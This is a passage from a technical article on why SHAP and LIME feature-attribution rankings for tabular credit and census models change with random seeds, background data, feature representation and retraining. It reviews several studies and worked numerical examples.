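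Going from 11 to 12 features is therefore enough to make a repeatable explanation random. With 12 features, setting `nsamples` to 4,094 removes the random draws but roughly doubles the computation.

With 11 features, the default attributions are repeatable for a fixed background but are not exact Shapley values. By default, the package gives nonzero attributions to at most ten features, so at least one of the 11 gets zero whatever its true contribution, and the regression divides the total among the rest. Setting `l1_reg="num_features(11)"` raises the limit to 11.

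### What the seed controls

SHAP's documentation for KernelSHAP lists a `seed` argument "for reproducibility" but does not explain which random draws it controls. The constructor's signature accepts extra keywords but does not name `seed`, which is described among the settings for the package's general explainer class. SHAP's release notes from version 0.44.0 to 0.52.0 have no entry on seeding KernelSHAP. An analyst therefore can't assume that the argument fixes the coalitions. It is safer to set NumPy's global seed as well, explain the same applicant twice and check that the attributions match.

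Other implementations handle random seeds differently. RAPIDS's *KernelExplainer*, which runs on graphics processors, has an explicit `random_state` argument. In the R package kernelshap, the seed did not control the random choice of background rows until version 0.9.1, according to the package's changelog (ModelOriented, 2025). Before that release, two analysts could set the same seed and still compare the applicant with different people.

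Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but not more accurate. The seed selects one of the many samples the program could have drawn, and the explanation still contains that sample's error.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) explained one prediction from a census income model 250 times and split the mean squared error into variance (the scatter between runs) and bias (the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many runs). Nearly all of the error was variance. As with permutation sampling, quadrupling the number of samples halves the typical error.

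KernelSHAP also has a provably unbiased version. The regression uses two quantities, how often features appear together in a coalition and how their presence relates to the model's output. The original estimates both from the same sampled coalitions, while the unbiased version calculates the first exactly and estimates only the second. Removing the bias this way isn't worth the added noise. For an additive model, the original regression fits the sampled points perfectly and returns the exact values from any adequate sample, but the unbiased version still has sampling noise.

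Covert and Lee's main improvement is to also evaluate the complement of every coalition they draw. They explained 100 predictions from each of four datasets and compared how many samples each version needed to reach the same error. Paired KernelSHAP needed the fewest on every dataset, so the table sets its sample count to 1.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP, unpaired | Unbiased, paired | Unbiased, unpaired |
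|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12.7 | 128.6 | 380.6 |
| Bank marketing | 7.4 | 90.6 | 176.5 |
| German credit | 13.7 | 422.2 | 17,437 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5 | 40.4 | 90.4 |

Pairing made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. The shap package already pairs most of its random draws, so its users should not expect a further ninefold gain. Olsen and Jullum found that version 0.46.0 does not pair coalitions containing exactly half of the features, such as eight out of 16. They could not tell whether this was deliberate.

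They also found that chance affects the regression weights as well as the selection of coalitions, because a coalition that the program draws twice gets twice the weight. They replaced the number of draws with its expected value, given that the program drew the coalition at least once. Together with full pairing, this reduced the number of coalitions needed for the same accuracy by 5 to 50 percent compared with the package.

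### Why pairing works

Covert and Lee proved that pairing reduces the variance, but only for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP and only for models that meet a certain condition. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved a benefit for the standard regression. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli and colleagues explain this benefit by showing that paired KernelSHAP matches a regression with every two-way interaction.

Let $s_i$ be +1 if feature $i$ is known and −1 if it is absent. An interaction that adds one point when features 1 and 2 are both known can be written as

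$$\frac{1}{4}\bigl(1+s_1+s_2+s_1s_2\bigr)$$

The terms $s_1$ and $s_2$ split the point equally between the two features, as the Shapley value requires. An additive formula can't represent the product $s_1s_2$, so the product acts as noise in an unpaired sample. Switching from a coalition to its complement reverses the signs of $s_1$ and $s_2$ but leaves their product unchanged. A paired regression depends only on the difference between the two coalitions' values, so the product cancels.

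Three-way interactions do not cancel in this way, which is why the incomplete sample of the three-way AND gave wrong values even though it consisted of complete pairs. PolySHAP can add these interactions to the regression, then divide each one equally among its members. With 16 features, the regression then has 696 coefficients, and the default budget of 2,080 coalitions is enough to estimate them. With 30 features, it has 4,525 coefficients, and the default budget is too small.

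Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks with between 8 and 101 features, explaining 30 predictions in each. Adding three-way interactions consistently reduced the error of paired KernelSHAP. The gains were modest with 60 or more features, because the budget could support only a few of the possible interactions.

### Filling whole layers

Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, reduce or remove the random draws instead. They group coalitions into layers, where layer 1 contains those with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. Their method, ST-SHAP, completes each layer before starting the next. It draws at random only from the last layer it reaches, and only if the budget doesn't cover that whole layer.

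For the credit table, these budgets are 32, 272, 1,392 and 5,032 coalitions. The third would give a repeatable answer with fewer coalitions than the default. Entering one of these budgets in the standard package does not have the same effect, because the package may include every coalition in a layer only at a larger budget. With ten features, for example, layer 1 has 20 coalitions, but according to Olsen and Jullum, the package includes all of them only when its budget is at least 52.

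Kelodjou and colleagues ran both methods 20 times on each of ten predictions from eight datasets. Whenever the budget completed a layer, ST-SHAP chose the same features in all 20 runs, as its design guarantees. To check whether the explanations were still good, they measured how well each regression fitted its own sampled coalitions, and found little difference between the methods. This is a weak test, because a regression can fit a few simple coalitions well and be wrong about the rest.

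They also propose using layer 1 alone, which needs only $2d$ coalitions. Each feature's score starts as the average of two jumps, one when it is added to nothing and one when it is added to everything else:

$$\tilde\phi_i=\frac{v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)+v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})}{2}$$

The method then shifts every feature's score by the same amount so that the total matches the model's output. The resulting scores are exact for models with at most two-way interactions. But if the three-way AND is part of the 16-feature credit table, each of its three features starts at 1/2, for a total of 1.5. To bring the total down to 1, the method subtracts 1/32 from each of the 16 scores. As a result, every run gives the three features that matter 0.469 each instead of 0.333, and the 13 that the model ignores −0.031 each instead of 0.

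Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer 1 with exact SHAP values and described the feature ranks as "almost the same", but their results for credit data show weaker agreement. For a random forest that predicts credit card default from 23 features, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.64 over ten people. Kendall correlation is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.64 means that about 18 percent of pairs were reversed. For house prices in Boston, the average was between 0.91 and 0.96, depending on the model.

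Olsen and Jullum tried a rule similar to ST-SHAP's that includes every coalition of a given size as soon as the budget allows. It worked well when the budget left no coalitions to draw at random, but its accuracy varied so much at other budgets that they rejected it. An analyst who uses ST-SHAP should therefore choose a budget that ends with a complete layer.

### Drawing the sizes evenly

Leverage-score sampling still draws coalitions at random but changes their probabilities. A leverage score measures how much influence one data point can have on a regression. Musco and Witter showed in 2025 that for KernelSHAP these scores make every coalition size equally likely. In the credit table, each of the 15 sizes then gets 6.7 percent of the draws, whereas sampling by the Shapley kernel gives 16 percent to coalitions of one feature and 3.8 percent to coalitions of eight. The regression reweights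 the drawn coalitions to correct for the new probabilities, so it still estimates the Shapley values.

Fumagalli and colleagues report that these draws give better estimates than draws by the kernel, and use them in all their regressions. The method also guarantees that the required number of coalitions grows only slightly faster than the number of features. This guarantee covers the overall fit of the regression, so two features with similar attributions may still be ranked in the wrong order.

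The same caution applies to Covert and Lee's stopping rule, which ends sampling when the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1 percent, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. If those attributions are +18 and −5 points, a 1 percent threshold allows a standard error of up to 0.23 points. Two features that differ by 0.2 points could then swap places in about a quarter of runs, if both have standard errors of that size and their errors are independent. An analyst who needs a reliable order should instead compare the standard error with the gaps between neighbouring features.

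### Error from the background rows

None of these improvements reduces the error from randomly sampling the background data. Hwang and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP, the method based on leverage scores, can both give a different explanation when only the background sample changes.

The reason is that interventional SHAP values are averages over the background. The program could explain the applicant against each background row separately, and the mean of those explanations would be her attributions for the whole background:

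$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi_i^{(b)}$$

Here $B$ is the number of rows and $\phi_i^{(b)}$ is the exact attribution when row $b$ is the only one. If the analyst draws the rows at random from a large training set, and the program draws $n$ coalitions, the variance of the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{B}+\frac{\tau_i^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_i$ measures how much the attribution varies between background rows and $\tau_i$ how much noise each coalition adds. More coalitions shrink only the second term.

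Suppose that with the full training set as the background, loan size leads savings by two points, and that this lead has a standard deviation of 20 points from one background row to another. With 100 rows, the lead's standard error is two points, so savings would rank above loan size in about 16 percent of samples, even if the program evaluated every coalition. With 400 rows, this would happen in about 2 percent of samples, but the default number of model evaluations for the credit table would rise from 208,000 to 832,000.

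Values described as "exact" in a package's documentation can still contain this error. The R package *kernelshap* returns exact values by default for up to eight features, but only "with respect to the selected background data", according to its documentation. If the analyst does not supply a background, the package selects up to 200 rows itself. The shap package can also reduce the background automatically, and since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, it has logged a message when it does so, according to its release notes.

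An analyst can separate the two errors by explaining the applicant ten times with the same background rows and ten times with rows redrawn for each run. The spread in the first ten runs comes from sampling coalitions, and any additional spread in the second ten comes from sampling the background.

### One applicant, two backgrounds

Instead of sampling rows from the full training set, the analyst may choose a different comparison group on purpose, which changes the estimand.

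Suppose each additional €1,000 borrowed raises the predicted risk of default by one percentage point, and each additional €1,000 of savings lowers it by two. An applicant with €2,000 in savings asks to borrow €20,000, and the model predicts a 42 percent risk. The bank could compare her with all its applicants or only with those who asked for large loans.

| | All applicants | Applicants for large loans |
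|---|---|---|
| Average loan | €8,000 | €17,000 |
| Average savings | €6,000 | €9,000 |
| Baseline risk | 22% | 25% |
| Credit to loan size | +12 | +3 |
| Credit to savings | +8 | +14 |
| Ranked first | Loan size | Savings |

Her loan is much larger than the average applicant's, but not much larger than the loans of others in the large-loan group, who also have more savings than she does. The model has no interactions, so KernelSHAP returns these values exactly from any adequate sample of coalitions. More computation won't make the two columns agree, because one explains why her risk is higher than a typical applicant's and the other explains why it is higher than that of people who want similar loans.

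### Summarising the background with k-means

For large datasets, SHAP's documentation suggests using a single reference row or summarising the background with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar rows and replaces each group with its centre. SHAP weights each centre by the number of rows it represents. In a Titanic tutorial by Contextual AI, an older version of the package warned that using 891 background rows could be slow and recommended such a summary.

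With a fixed seed, k-means gives the same centres every time, which removes the variation caused by drawing rows at random. But each centre is an average of the people in its cluster and may not match any real person, and the model's output for that average generally differs from its average output for the people themselves.

Suppose the model adds 30 points of risk if savings are below €5,000, and one point for each €1,000 of loan. The applicant has €2,000 in savings, and her loan is €20,000 above average. Half of the people in the background data have no savings, and the other half have €12,000.

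With the full background, savings add an average of 15 points to the baseline because half of the people are below the threshold. The applicant's savings therefore get 30 − 15 = 15 points and her loan size gets 20, so loan size ranks first. If a single centre replaces the background, its savings of €6,000 are above the threshold and add nothing to the baseline. Savings then get 30 points and rank first, and this reversal would occur on every run that uses the summary.

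Two centres could fix the example by separating the people with savings from those without. But in a table with many columns, the groups may not split at the thresholds the model uses. The analyst can check the summary by comparing the model's average output on the full background with its weighted average output on the centres. If they differ, the summary has changed the baseline. Even if they match, the summary may still have changed the values of other coalitions.

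Compress-then-explain (CTE) also shrinks the background before running SHAP, but it keeps real rows, chosen so that their joint distribution stays close to the full dataset's. The full dataset is still the intended background, so the difference between the compressed and full explanations is estimation error, which keeping more rows can reduce.

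## How often do rankings change when only the seed changes?

On one credit dataset, two runs of SHAP on the same prediction ranked different features first 43 percent of the time. But in a study of census data, SHAP rankings barely changed between seeds. How often rankings change depends mainly on how far apart the attributions are relative to their random error, and on which random draws the new seed changes.

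### The chance of a swap

Suppose the exact attribution of loan size exceeds that of savings by $D$, and the estimated difference varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s$. If the error is normally distributed, a single run puts savings first with probability

$$p=\Phi(-D/s)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Two independent runs disagree when exactly one of them puts savings first, which has probability $2p(1-p)$.

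| Gap between the features, $D/s$ | Savings ranks first in one run | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Features with close scores can easily swap ranks when the seed changes, even if each score looks precise. If loan size averages 10 points and savings averages 9, and each score has an independent standard error of 0.7 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about one point. Two runs will then disagree about which feature ranks higher about 27 percent of the time.

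SHAP attributions must add up to a fixed total, so their errors are not quite independent, which can make $s$ larger. With only two features, $s$ is twice the standard error of either attribution.

A 16-feature ranking has 15 pairs of neighbouring features. If every neighbouring gap were $2s$ and the swaps were independent, two runs would differ somewhere in the list about half the time. Someone who checked only the top feature would see a change in about 4 percent of comparisons and call the explanations stable.

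An attribution that averages many random draws can reasonably be assumed to be normally distributed. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use this assumption to test whether chance could explain a feature's lead. When the runner-up is the closest rival, the lead must be about two standard errors to pass at a 5 percent error rate. They applied the test to SHAP rankings for a neural network trained on German credit data. For more than a quarter of the applicants, even the top feature failed the test. A failed test means that noise could have produced the ranking, not that the ranking is wrong.

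### Five runs on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues, who described Alice's two top-three lists with no feature in common, also measured how often rankings change between runs. They trained five types of model on four datasets, kept each trained model fixed, and explained every prediction in a test set five times, using 100 newly drawn background rows each time. Five runs give ten pairs to compare for each prediction. The table shows their KernelSHAP results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data.

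| Dataset | Rows | Features | Leading feature differs | Top-three set differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| ACS Income (US census survey) | 45,960 | 8 | – | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

The Give Me Some Credit dataset contains records of borrowers, used to predict serious payment problems within two years. Its test set has 9,000 people, so the last row summarises 90,000 comparisons.

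Hwang and colleagues compare each distance with a reference level, which is the average distance between randomly scrambled copies of a shared ranking. For the top three features, the exact level does not matter, because replacing even one feature gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, which is above the level of about 0.3 for German Credit. The 49 percent is therefore the share of run pairs whose top-three sets differ.

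The same explanations look stable by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes in the attributions. The share of comparisons above the reference level rounds to zero on all four datasets. But this level is lenient, because it comes from dividing 40 percentage points of attribution among the features at random. Under the formula, it is at least 12.5 points for ten features. If a borrower's attributions total five points in absolute size, any other explanation with the same total is within 10 points of hers, even if it reverses the whole ranking.

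On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top-ranked feature changed at least once in five runs for 67.7 percent of borrowers. Among those borrowers, it differed in about 63 percent of pairs of runs. At least three features must have ranked first for some of them, because if only two features had alternated, at most six of the ten pairs would differ, with the runs split three to two.

The redrawn background rows are the likely cause. With ten features or fewer, the budget of 1,024 coalitions covers every coalition, so KernelSHAP doesn't need to sample them. Rankings also changed less with larger backgrounds. With 1,600 rows, the top three differed in 19 percent of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, down from 49 percent. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows brought the rate to roughly zero. On German Credit, 9 to 13 percent of comparisons for the two neural networks still differed with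 the full training set as background, because with 16 features KernelSHAP had to sample coalitions. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) had already found that larger backgrounds make SHAP values and rankings more stable.

Rankings changed much more often in a test on heart rhythm data with 278 features. KernelSHAP kept ten features per explanation, and two runs typically shared only about five. The top three differed in 78 to 84 percent of comparisons and the leading feature in 34 to 38 percent. This test changed the dataset, the number of features and the selection step together, so it does not show how much each contributed to the increase.

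### Confident predictions

Alice's model gave her a 94 percent probability of being a bad credit risk. Her five explanations follow, with attributions in percentage points.

| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 5.5 | 2.8 to 6.5 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 5.0 | 2.5 to 6.5 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 4.2 | 1.8 to 8.8 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
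| Credit history | 3.8 | 0.5 to 4.7 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 2.0 | 1.5 to 7.0 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.4 | 0.4 to 8.4 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

The median attributions of the first four features differ by at most 1.7 points, while each feature's attribution varies by about four points or more between runs. The existing credit lines feature got 8.4 points in one run and 0.4 in three others.

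Alice is an extreme case. No single feature ranked in her top three in four or more of the five runs, whereas the typical German Credit applicant had three features that did.

Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for confident predictions, with a probability above 90 or below 10 percent, and uncertain ones, with a probability between 40 and 60 percent. The uncertain predictions usually had less stable explanations. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, the confident predictions had the less stable explanations for several types of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions in these cases are small and close together, so a slight change reorders them, but they did not test this by measuring the gaps within individual explanations.

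### Other ways to choose the background

K-means summaries greatly reduced the variation between runs, but often gave a different ranking from the full training set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 percent of the explanations based on k-means had different top three features from the explanation based on the full set. With randomly drawn rows, only 6 percent did. An analyst who looked only at agreement between runs would have preferred k-means.

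Compress-then-explain (CTE), which selects representative real rows, had mixed results. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, it reduced disagreement about the top feature from 42.9 to 32.0 percent. On German Credit and Diabetes, CTE's disagreement rates were 4.9 and 7.3 percent, slightly higher than with random rows. CTE's row selection can also depend on a seed.

In these experiments, Hwang and colleagues used only five runs per prediction and one test split per dataset, and they did not test LIME. They could not fix the seed that KernelSHAP uses to sample coalitions, so the German Credit figures mix two sources of error. For some neural networks, the sampled and full-background explanations also came from runs whose reconstructed predictions did not match, so the decision tree is the safer example for k-means. The reruns hold the model fixed, but in practice a bank may also retrain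 it. On the two smaller datasets, retraining with a new seed generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, but on the two larger ones it changed them less.

### A forest with stable rankings

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) found much less variation. The model was a 200-tree random forest that uses 12 census features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel explained its predictions for 120 people, running KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times on each, and compared the runs to measure each method's noise floor.

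| Change from a new seed alone (medians) | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation of the rankings | 0.997 | 0.944 |
| Top-three overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Change in age's share of total attribution | 0.09 points | 0.44 points |

With 12 features, swapping two adjacent features lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.993. The SHAP median of 0.997 lies between no change and a single swap. LIME's 0.944 corresponds to more movement, for example one feature moving three places and two other adjacent pairs swapping. Much of that movement must be below the top three, since the typical top-three set did not change.

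The study's main purpose was to test the effect of grouping ages into bins before the model receives them. The rankings barely changed, with a median top-three overlap of 1.00 for every binning. LIME's rankings before and after binning correlated at 0.986 or higher, compared with 0.944 between two seeds. Binning therefore changed LIME's rankings less than a new seed did, but this doesn't show that binning makes LIME more stable, because the explanations before and after binning used the same seed and so the same random draws.

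Some of Patel's LIME settings also favoured stability. Each run used 5,000 artificial people and kept all 12 features, so no feature could drop out of the list. Zhou and colleagues got less stable rankings on breast cancer data, using 1,000 samples and selecting only five features.

### Is SHAP more stable than LIME?

SHAP was more consistent than LIME in Patel's study, but it also used far more computation. KernelSHAP evaluated 1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows each, or 60,000 model inputs per explanation, while LIME used 5,000. LIME's noise in the age attribution was about five times SHAP's. Twelve times as many samples would reduce LIME's noise by a factor of about 3.5, so the difference in the number of inputs could account for most of the gap.

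Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, compared the two methods using more runs. They explained 50 predictions from each of four datasets 50 times with each method, then estimated the distribution of every feature's attributions. For two features with distributions $p$ and $q$, they define the separation as

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

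The separation between two features is 0 if their distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated by at least a chosen threshold. Conti and colleagues set this threshold at 0.9.

If both features have normal errors with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the separation depends only on the gap $D$:

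$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{D}{2\sigma}$$

The 0.9 threshold then requires a gap of about $2.7\sigma$. If the errors are also independent, a single run would put the two features in the wrong order about 3 percent of the time, and two runs would disagree about 6 percent of the time. So a $k$-stable list can still change between runs, especially if it contains many features near the threshold.

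For random forests, the comparison came out as follows.

| Dataset | SHAP more stable | Tied | LIME more stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Mobile phone prices | 84% | 12% | 4% |

SHAP's rankings were also more stable between runs than LIME's for logistic regression, single decision trees and support vector machines. The driving study *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* found a similar result on a dataset of vehicle messages, although it ran each method only three times. Averaged over many samples, SHAP's top three features overlapped more between runs than LIME's.

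Conti and colleagues found that SHAP returned practically identical attributions on every run on the Churn and Diabetes datasets. They gave LIME and SHAP the same background dataset and number of samples, which keeps the comparison consistent. But with the background fixed, only SHAP's coalition sampling can vary, and a large enough sample removes that variation too. Using the same number of samples also means more model evaluations for SHAP than for LIME.

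Conti and colleagues warn that a method could get a perfect score by returning the same arbitrary numbers on every run. The measure can also count two features as separated when their average attributions are equal, if one varies much more than the other. With normal errors, a spread about 11 times as large is enough to pass the 0.9 threshold, even though each feature is equally likely to rank above the other.

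### Changing the input gives a different result

The comparison between SHAP and LIME can reverse when a study changes the input instead of the seed. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, made 20 slightly altered copies of each input and measured how much the explanation changed. Across 32 datasets, KernelSHAP was generally more sensitive than LIME. In one group of high-accuracy models, KernelSHAP's average sensitivity was 1.362 and LIME's was 0.181.

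The result of 1.362 may reflect both seed noise and a change in the model's behavior on the altered input, so this test does not measure the noise floor. Pereira and colleagues gave each method 200 samples per explanation, and their datasets had 93 features on average, so KernelSHAP could evaluate only a tiny share of the coalitions. Explaining the unaltered input several times would have shown how much of the 1.362 came from sampling alone.

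Low sensitivity does not make LIME's explanations better. In most groups, LIME scored worse than KernelSHAP on the study's main measure of faithfulness, which checks whether changing the features with large attributions also changes the prediction. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), by contrast, reports that LIME is less stable than SHAP, but its credibility index is not a pure seed comparison either.

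### Why the seed studies differ

Part of the contrast between the Give Me Some Credit and census results comes from the choice of summary statistic. Patel reports the median top-three overlap, which is 1.00 whenever more than half of the comparisons have the same top three. On Give Me Some Credit, 51 percent of comparisons did, so the median there would also be 1.00, even though the top three changed in the other 49 percent.

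The studies also differ in which random draws they vary. Patel attributes KernelSHAP's noise to the sampling of coalitions and uses 40 training rows as the background. The 0.997 correlation therefore appears to leave out the error from redrawing those rows, which is probably the main source of change on Give Me Some Credit. Drawing 40 new rows for each run would give about 1.6 times as much background error as drawing 100, so the size of the background cannot explain Patel's stable rankings.

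The two diabetes results support this explanation. Conti and colleagues found SHAP almost perfectly repeatable on a diabetes dataset, while Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed in 30 percent of comparisons on what appears to be the same data. With only eight features, KernelSHAP can evaluate all 256 coalitions, so no randomness remains once the background is fixed. However, the two studies also used different models, so the background may not explain the whole difference.

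Larger gaps between the top features could make the census rankings more stable even with the same amount of noise. Neither study reports the gaps for individual predictions, so this is untested. Model type may also matter. Hwang and colleagues found that neural networks often had less stable explanations than other models, but not on every dataset, and they do not claim that model type was the cause.

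Someone could test the background explanation by rerunning Patel's forest with 40 new rows for each seed and counting how often the top three features change. If the rankings stayed stable, the next step would be to compare the gaps between the leading features in the two datasets.

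## Would exact computation settle the ranking?

Exact computation would settle the ranking for one model, one table and one background dataset. But the bank could have recorded an applicant's age in years or in bands, and it could have trained another model that predicts equally well from different features. Either choice can change the ranking without any sampling error. (With path-dependent TreeSHAP, the split order can change it too.)

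### How the table presents a feature

In the three-way AND, loan size, savings and credit history each have an exact Shapley value of 1/3. Suppose the bank combines savings and credit history into a single column, "financial record", that holds both values. Every applicant gets the same output as before, but there are now only two players, and each has a value of 1/2. Loan size now ties with the financial record, although savings and credit history together had 2/3.

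Grouping a feature's values into broad bands can also change the ranking. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of four loan applicants aged 30, 40, 50 and 40. Ann, the 30-year-old, is young for this group. If the bank sorts the ages into "below 50" and "50 and above", she shares a band with two of the other three, and her age no longer stands out.

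Suppose a simple model's predicted risk falls by one point for each year of age, and Ann's education adds 5 points. The average age is 40, so her age adds 10 points and ranks first. Then suppose the bank keeps the model but replaces each age with the median of its band, which is 40 for the younger three applicants and 50 for the other. The average becomes 42.5, so Ann's age adds only 2.5 points and ranks below her education. Both calculations are exact, but the second explains the prediction for a 40-year-old, which is 10 points lower than Ann's own.

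Hwang and colleagues found the same effect for a real person in US census data, using an XGBoost model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Age ranked first, with an attribution of 0.99, when it was expressed in years. Grouping it into 12 bands of equal width, with the same model, lowered its attribution to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. Someone who wanted age to look unimportant could choose bands that lower its rank.

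In another set of experiments, they retrained the model for each set of bands, so the model changed along with the representation. Among the 46,144 people in the income data, age moved by as many as 20 places. When it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. (The ranking has many more than eight places because five of the eight features are categorical and each category gets its own column.) In a second dataset, which covers public health insurance for 25,524 people, combining White and Black respondents into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, because a merged category can't show a difference between the groups it combines.

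These results are compatible with Patel's finding that binning ages barely changed the typical ranking. The 20-place moves are extremes, and the falls of three to five places are only for people whose top-ranked feature had been age.

### Equally accurate models with opposite rankings

Suppose that risk depends equally on income and savings, so that each standard deviation below average in either adds one point. A model could instead give income a weight of $1+\delta$ and savings a weight of $1-\delta$. The mean squared change in its predictions would be

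$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta^2(x_1-x_2)^2\bigr]=2\delta^2(1-\rho)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are income and savings in standard deviations and $\rho$ is their correlation. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a correlation of 0.98, this is 0.0004, or about 0.01 percent of the variance in risk that the two features explain. If they were uncorrelated, it would be 1 percent.

A model with weights of 1.1 on income and 0.9 on savings therefore predicts practically as well as one with 0.9 and 1.1. For an applicant who is equally far below average on both features, exact SHAP ranks income first under the first model and savings first under the second. Some applicants would get the same ranking from both models. For an applicant whose income is 2 standard deviations below average and whose savings are 1.6 below, the attributions to income and savings are 2.2 and 1.44 under the first model and 1.8 and 1.76 under the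 second, so income ranks first under both.

Boosted trees can magnify an arbitrary choice between correlated features, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) explain in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. Each new tree fits the errors that the earlier trees left. If the first tree splits on income, it removes part of the signal that income and savings share. Both features are then less useful to later trees, but income keeps a slight advantage, which accumulates.

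They tested this on simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. In a single model, the top feature's share of its group's importance rose steadily with the number of trees. When they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the attributions, the share stayed flat. Training a bigger model can therefore make the ranking harder to reproduce.

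### The impossibility theorem

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) state the conflict between such models as a theorem. They rank features by global importance, the average absolute SHAP value over many people, and define three properties of a ranking.

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model.
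- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, one model attributes more to the first feature and another attributes more to the second. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property.

Suppose a complete ranking places income above savings. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for every model, so it is unfaithful to the models that rely more on savings. The reverse order is unfaithful to the models that rely more on income. So no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof passed a computer check in Lean, a language for verifying mathematics. It doesn't involve sampling error or anything specific to SHAP, so it applies to any method that gives each feature a score.

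The paper also predicts how unequal the attributions will be. Under its formula for boosted trees, the feature chosen first has $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the others, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In the paper's own tests at that correlation, the first feature had only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits as the others, depending on tree depth. The impossibility proof does not rely on this formula.

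### What if the ranking may contain ties?

Caraker and colleagues summarise their theorem as "pick two", but under their definitions, faithfulness conflicts with stability even without completeness. A ranking is faithful only if it orders any two features with different attributions, so a list that leaves income and savings tied is unfaithful to both models.

The trade-off works if faithfulness means only that the ranking never contradicts the model. A tie contradicts neither model, so a list with ties can be both faithful and stable. Under this definition, the impossibility holds only when the ranking must have no ties.

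*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) had already proposed a ranking of this kind. It ranks one feature above another only if that order holds in every good model, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. A single exception is enough to leave a pair unranked, so the result depends on how much error a model can have and still count as good. The paper acknowledges that there is no clear way to choose this limit and that a neural network may have too many good versions to examine.

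Caraker and colleagues' own method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), averages each feature's importance across perhaps 25 models trained with different seeds, instead of requiring unanimity. If the difference between two features' averages is not statistically significant, the analyst reports a tie, which is the right answer when the features are truly interchangeable.

Real features are rarely interchangeable, and small differences between them take many models to detect. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Their order flipped 45 percent of the time with single models and 30 percent with averages of 25 models.

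The paper reports no flips when averaging over 50 models and concludes that perimeter is slightly more important. But the experiment had only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 presumably used the same ones and could not differ. The paper's own formula suggests that about 120 models are needed to reduce the flip rate to 5 percent.

### What if there is only one model?

For a single frozen model, exact SHAP gives a ranking that is faithful and, unless features tie, complete. The theorem cannot show that this ranking is wrong. Caraker and colleagues accept this and say their result describes the set of possible models, not one deployed model. The theorem matters when the bank retrains its model or an auditor trains another version.

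Even then, correlated features do not always swap. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, two features with true coefficients of 1.05 and 0.95 flipped about 48 percent of the time across 20 XGBoost models. With coefficients of 1.10 and 0.90, they never flipped. (Elsewhere the paper says that at this correlation the coefficients must differ by about 0.9, so the threshold is uncertain.)

The paper found no unstable pairs in 32,581 Lending Club loans, although the data contained three correlated pairs. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was three times as important. Retraining is likely to swap the ranks of two features only if they are similarly important as well as highly correlated.

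To find out how common this is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, more than 10 percent of the models disagreed with the majority about which ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable. The rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest.

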